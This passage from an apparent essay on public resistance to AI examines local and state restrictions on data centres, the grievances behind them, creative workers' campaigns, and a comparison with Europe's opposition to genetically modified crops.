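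Places that hold such votes probably already had strong opposition, so the results do not show that every town would vote the same way. Still, the votes show what people chose when they had a real decision to make, which polls about AI cannot do. The result was binding in 32 of Miklian's 42 questions, and voters were turning down tax revenue.

States have begun to act too. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in 2026. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, for up to a year, according to the press release in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Hochul wants to use the time to write rules, including some to keep residents from paying for new power lines. She also wants to repeal the sales tax exemption for the biggest sites. The pause delays construction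 and may change its terms, but does not forbid it.

### Whose grievances these were

Hochul's reasons were local. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, and she also mentioned water and noise (King (2026), *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Residents who speak at public meetings give similar reasons. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, analysed transcripts of 1,707 local government meetings. Land use, electricity, infrastructure, utilities and water came up most often, each in roughly a quarter to two fifths of the discussions. Discussions were more hostile when members of the public made up a larger share of the speakers.

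Rauh and colleagues chose their topics in advance and included none on artists or AI itself, so they could not have found complaints about either. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) instead used software to group the arguments in Reddit posts. Resource use made up 42.8 per cent of the opposing arguments and secretive or disputed planning 34.2 per cent. The two smaller groups concerned politics and corporate accountability. Neither study found evidence that lost creative work was an important reason for opposition.

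Dislike of AI in general may have played a larger part than these lists suggest. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 American adults in June, and 65 per cent opposed a new data centre for AI in their area. Opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". But when asked about five possible influences, including the development of AI, around 80 per cent of opponents said that all five had affected their judgement. The project also cites polls from six months earlier, in which a little under half the public was willing to support a local data centre, compared with about a fifth in June. Data centres did not start using much more water in those six months, so water use is unlikely to explain the fall, though differences in the polls' wording might explain some of it.

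The same survey suggests that many opponents would accept a data centre on better terms. The median person who did not support a local data centre would have supported one in return for a $10,000 tax rebate, although 22 per cent would have wanted more than $1 million. A town that accepted such an offer would stop opposing the developer, and musicians would gain nothing.

Some artists' groups want to ally with the residents. The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message Directly* (2026) describes a protest in June 2026 in which a plane towed a "Say no to Suno" banner over an investors' meeting in Santa Monica. The article argues that companies take creative work from artists and land, water and power from residents. That is a reasonable basis for an alliance, but the argument comes from the artists' side, and there is little evidence so far that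 residents have taken up the artists' cause.

| Restriction | Who could refuse | What changed | Creative workers' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp ban | The company | One shop excludes generated music | Large |
| Steam disclosure | Valve | Labels replaced some refusals | Small |
| Academy rules | Film workers who belong to the Academy | AI roles and scripts cannot compete | Large |
| British opt-out plan | Ministers and Parliament | Plan dropped, law unchanged | Large |
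| Digital replica laws | State legislatures | Consent or disclosure | Large, helped by fear of fakes |
| Nudification ban | EU legislators | One use prohibited | Slight |
| Data centre restrictions | Councils, voters and governors | Pauses, bans and relocations | Slight |

Creative workers' campaigns were most effective in their own industries and in copyright law. The restrictions they won there do not prevent a company from building a more powerful system or selling it to customers outside those industries. Opposition to data centres could do that, at least for a while, because it affects the supply of computing that every AI company depends on. But that opposition comes from concerns about electricity bills and water and from distrust of large companies, and it would probably be nearly as strong if AI had never produced creative work.

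### Modified crops in Europe

Public opposition has held back genetically modified crops in Europe for much longer. The first modified soya arrived there in 1996, soon after the British government admitted that BSE, a cattle disease, had probably infected people. That year Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a paste made from modified tomatoes, which was clearly labelled, cheaper than ordinary paste and popular with shoppers. By 1999 campaigners and newspapers had turned opinion against modified food, and the large British supermarkets were removing it from their own-brand products.

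Governments then restricted the growing of genetically modified crops. The EU approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, after several member states said they would block them. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a case against the delay at the World Trade Organization in 2006, but European farming hardly changed. Since 2015 each EU country has been able to ban the growing of a modified crop that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so. Farmers in the EU now grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

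Opponents of the new crops had several advantages over the cinema musicians. A seed company needed official approval to sell a crop, so a few reluctant governments could stop it by doing nothing, whereas theatre owners in 1928 needed nobody's approval to install sound equipment. Shoppers, unlike cinema-goers, gave up very little by refusing them, since ordinary soya and tomatoes tasted the same and cost about as much, and most of the benefit went to farmers and seed companies. People also feared for their own health, which is a stronger motive than sympathy for someone else's job.

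Even so, Europeans avoided genetically modified crops only where it was cheap to do so. European farmers still feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it modified, because they have no affordable substitute in such quantities. Shops do not have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs, and few customers ask. Book buyers are similarly unlikely to be told, or to ask, whether AI made the picture on the jacket.

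Data centres are the part of the AI industry that most resembles genetically modified crops, because builders need permission in advance and most neighbours see little benefit. Generated music is more like genetically modified animal feed, except that Bandcamp has behaved rather like the British supermarkets of 1999. But Bandcamp is a small shop, while those supermarkets sold most of Britain's food. It also relies on customers to recognise generated music by ear, whereas laboratories could test food shipments for modified genes.
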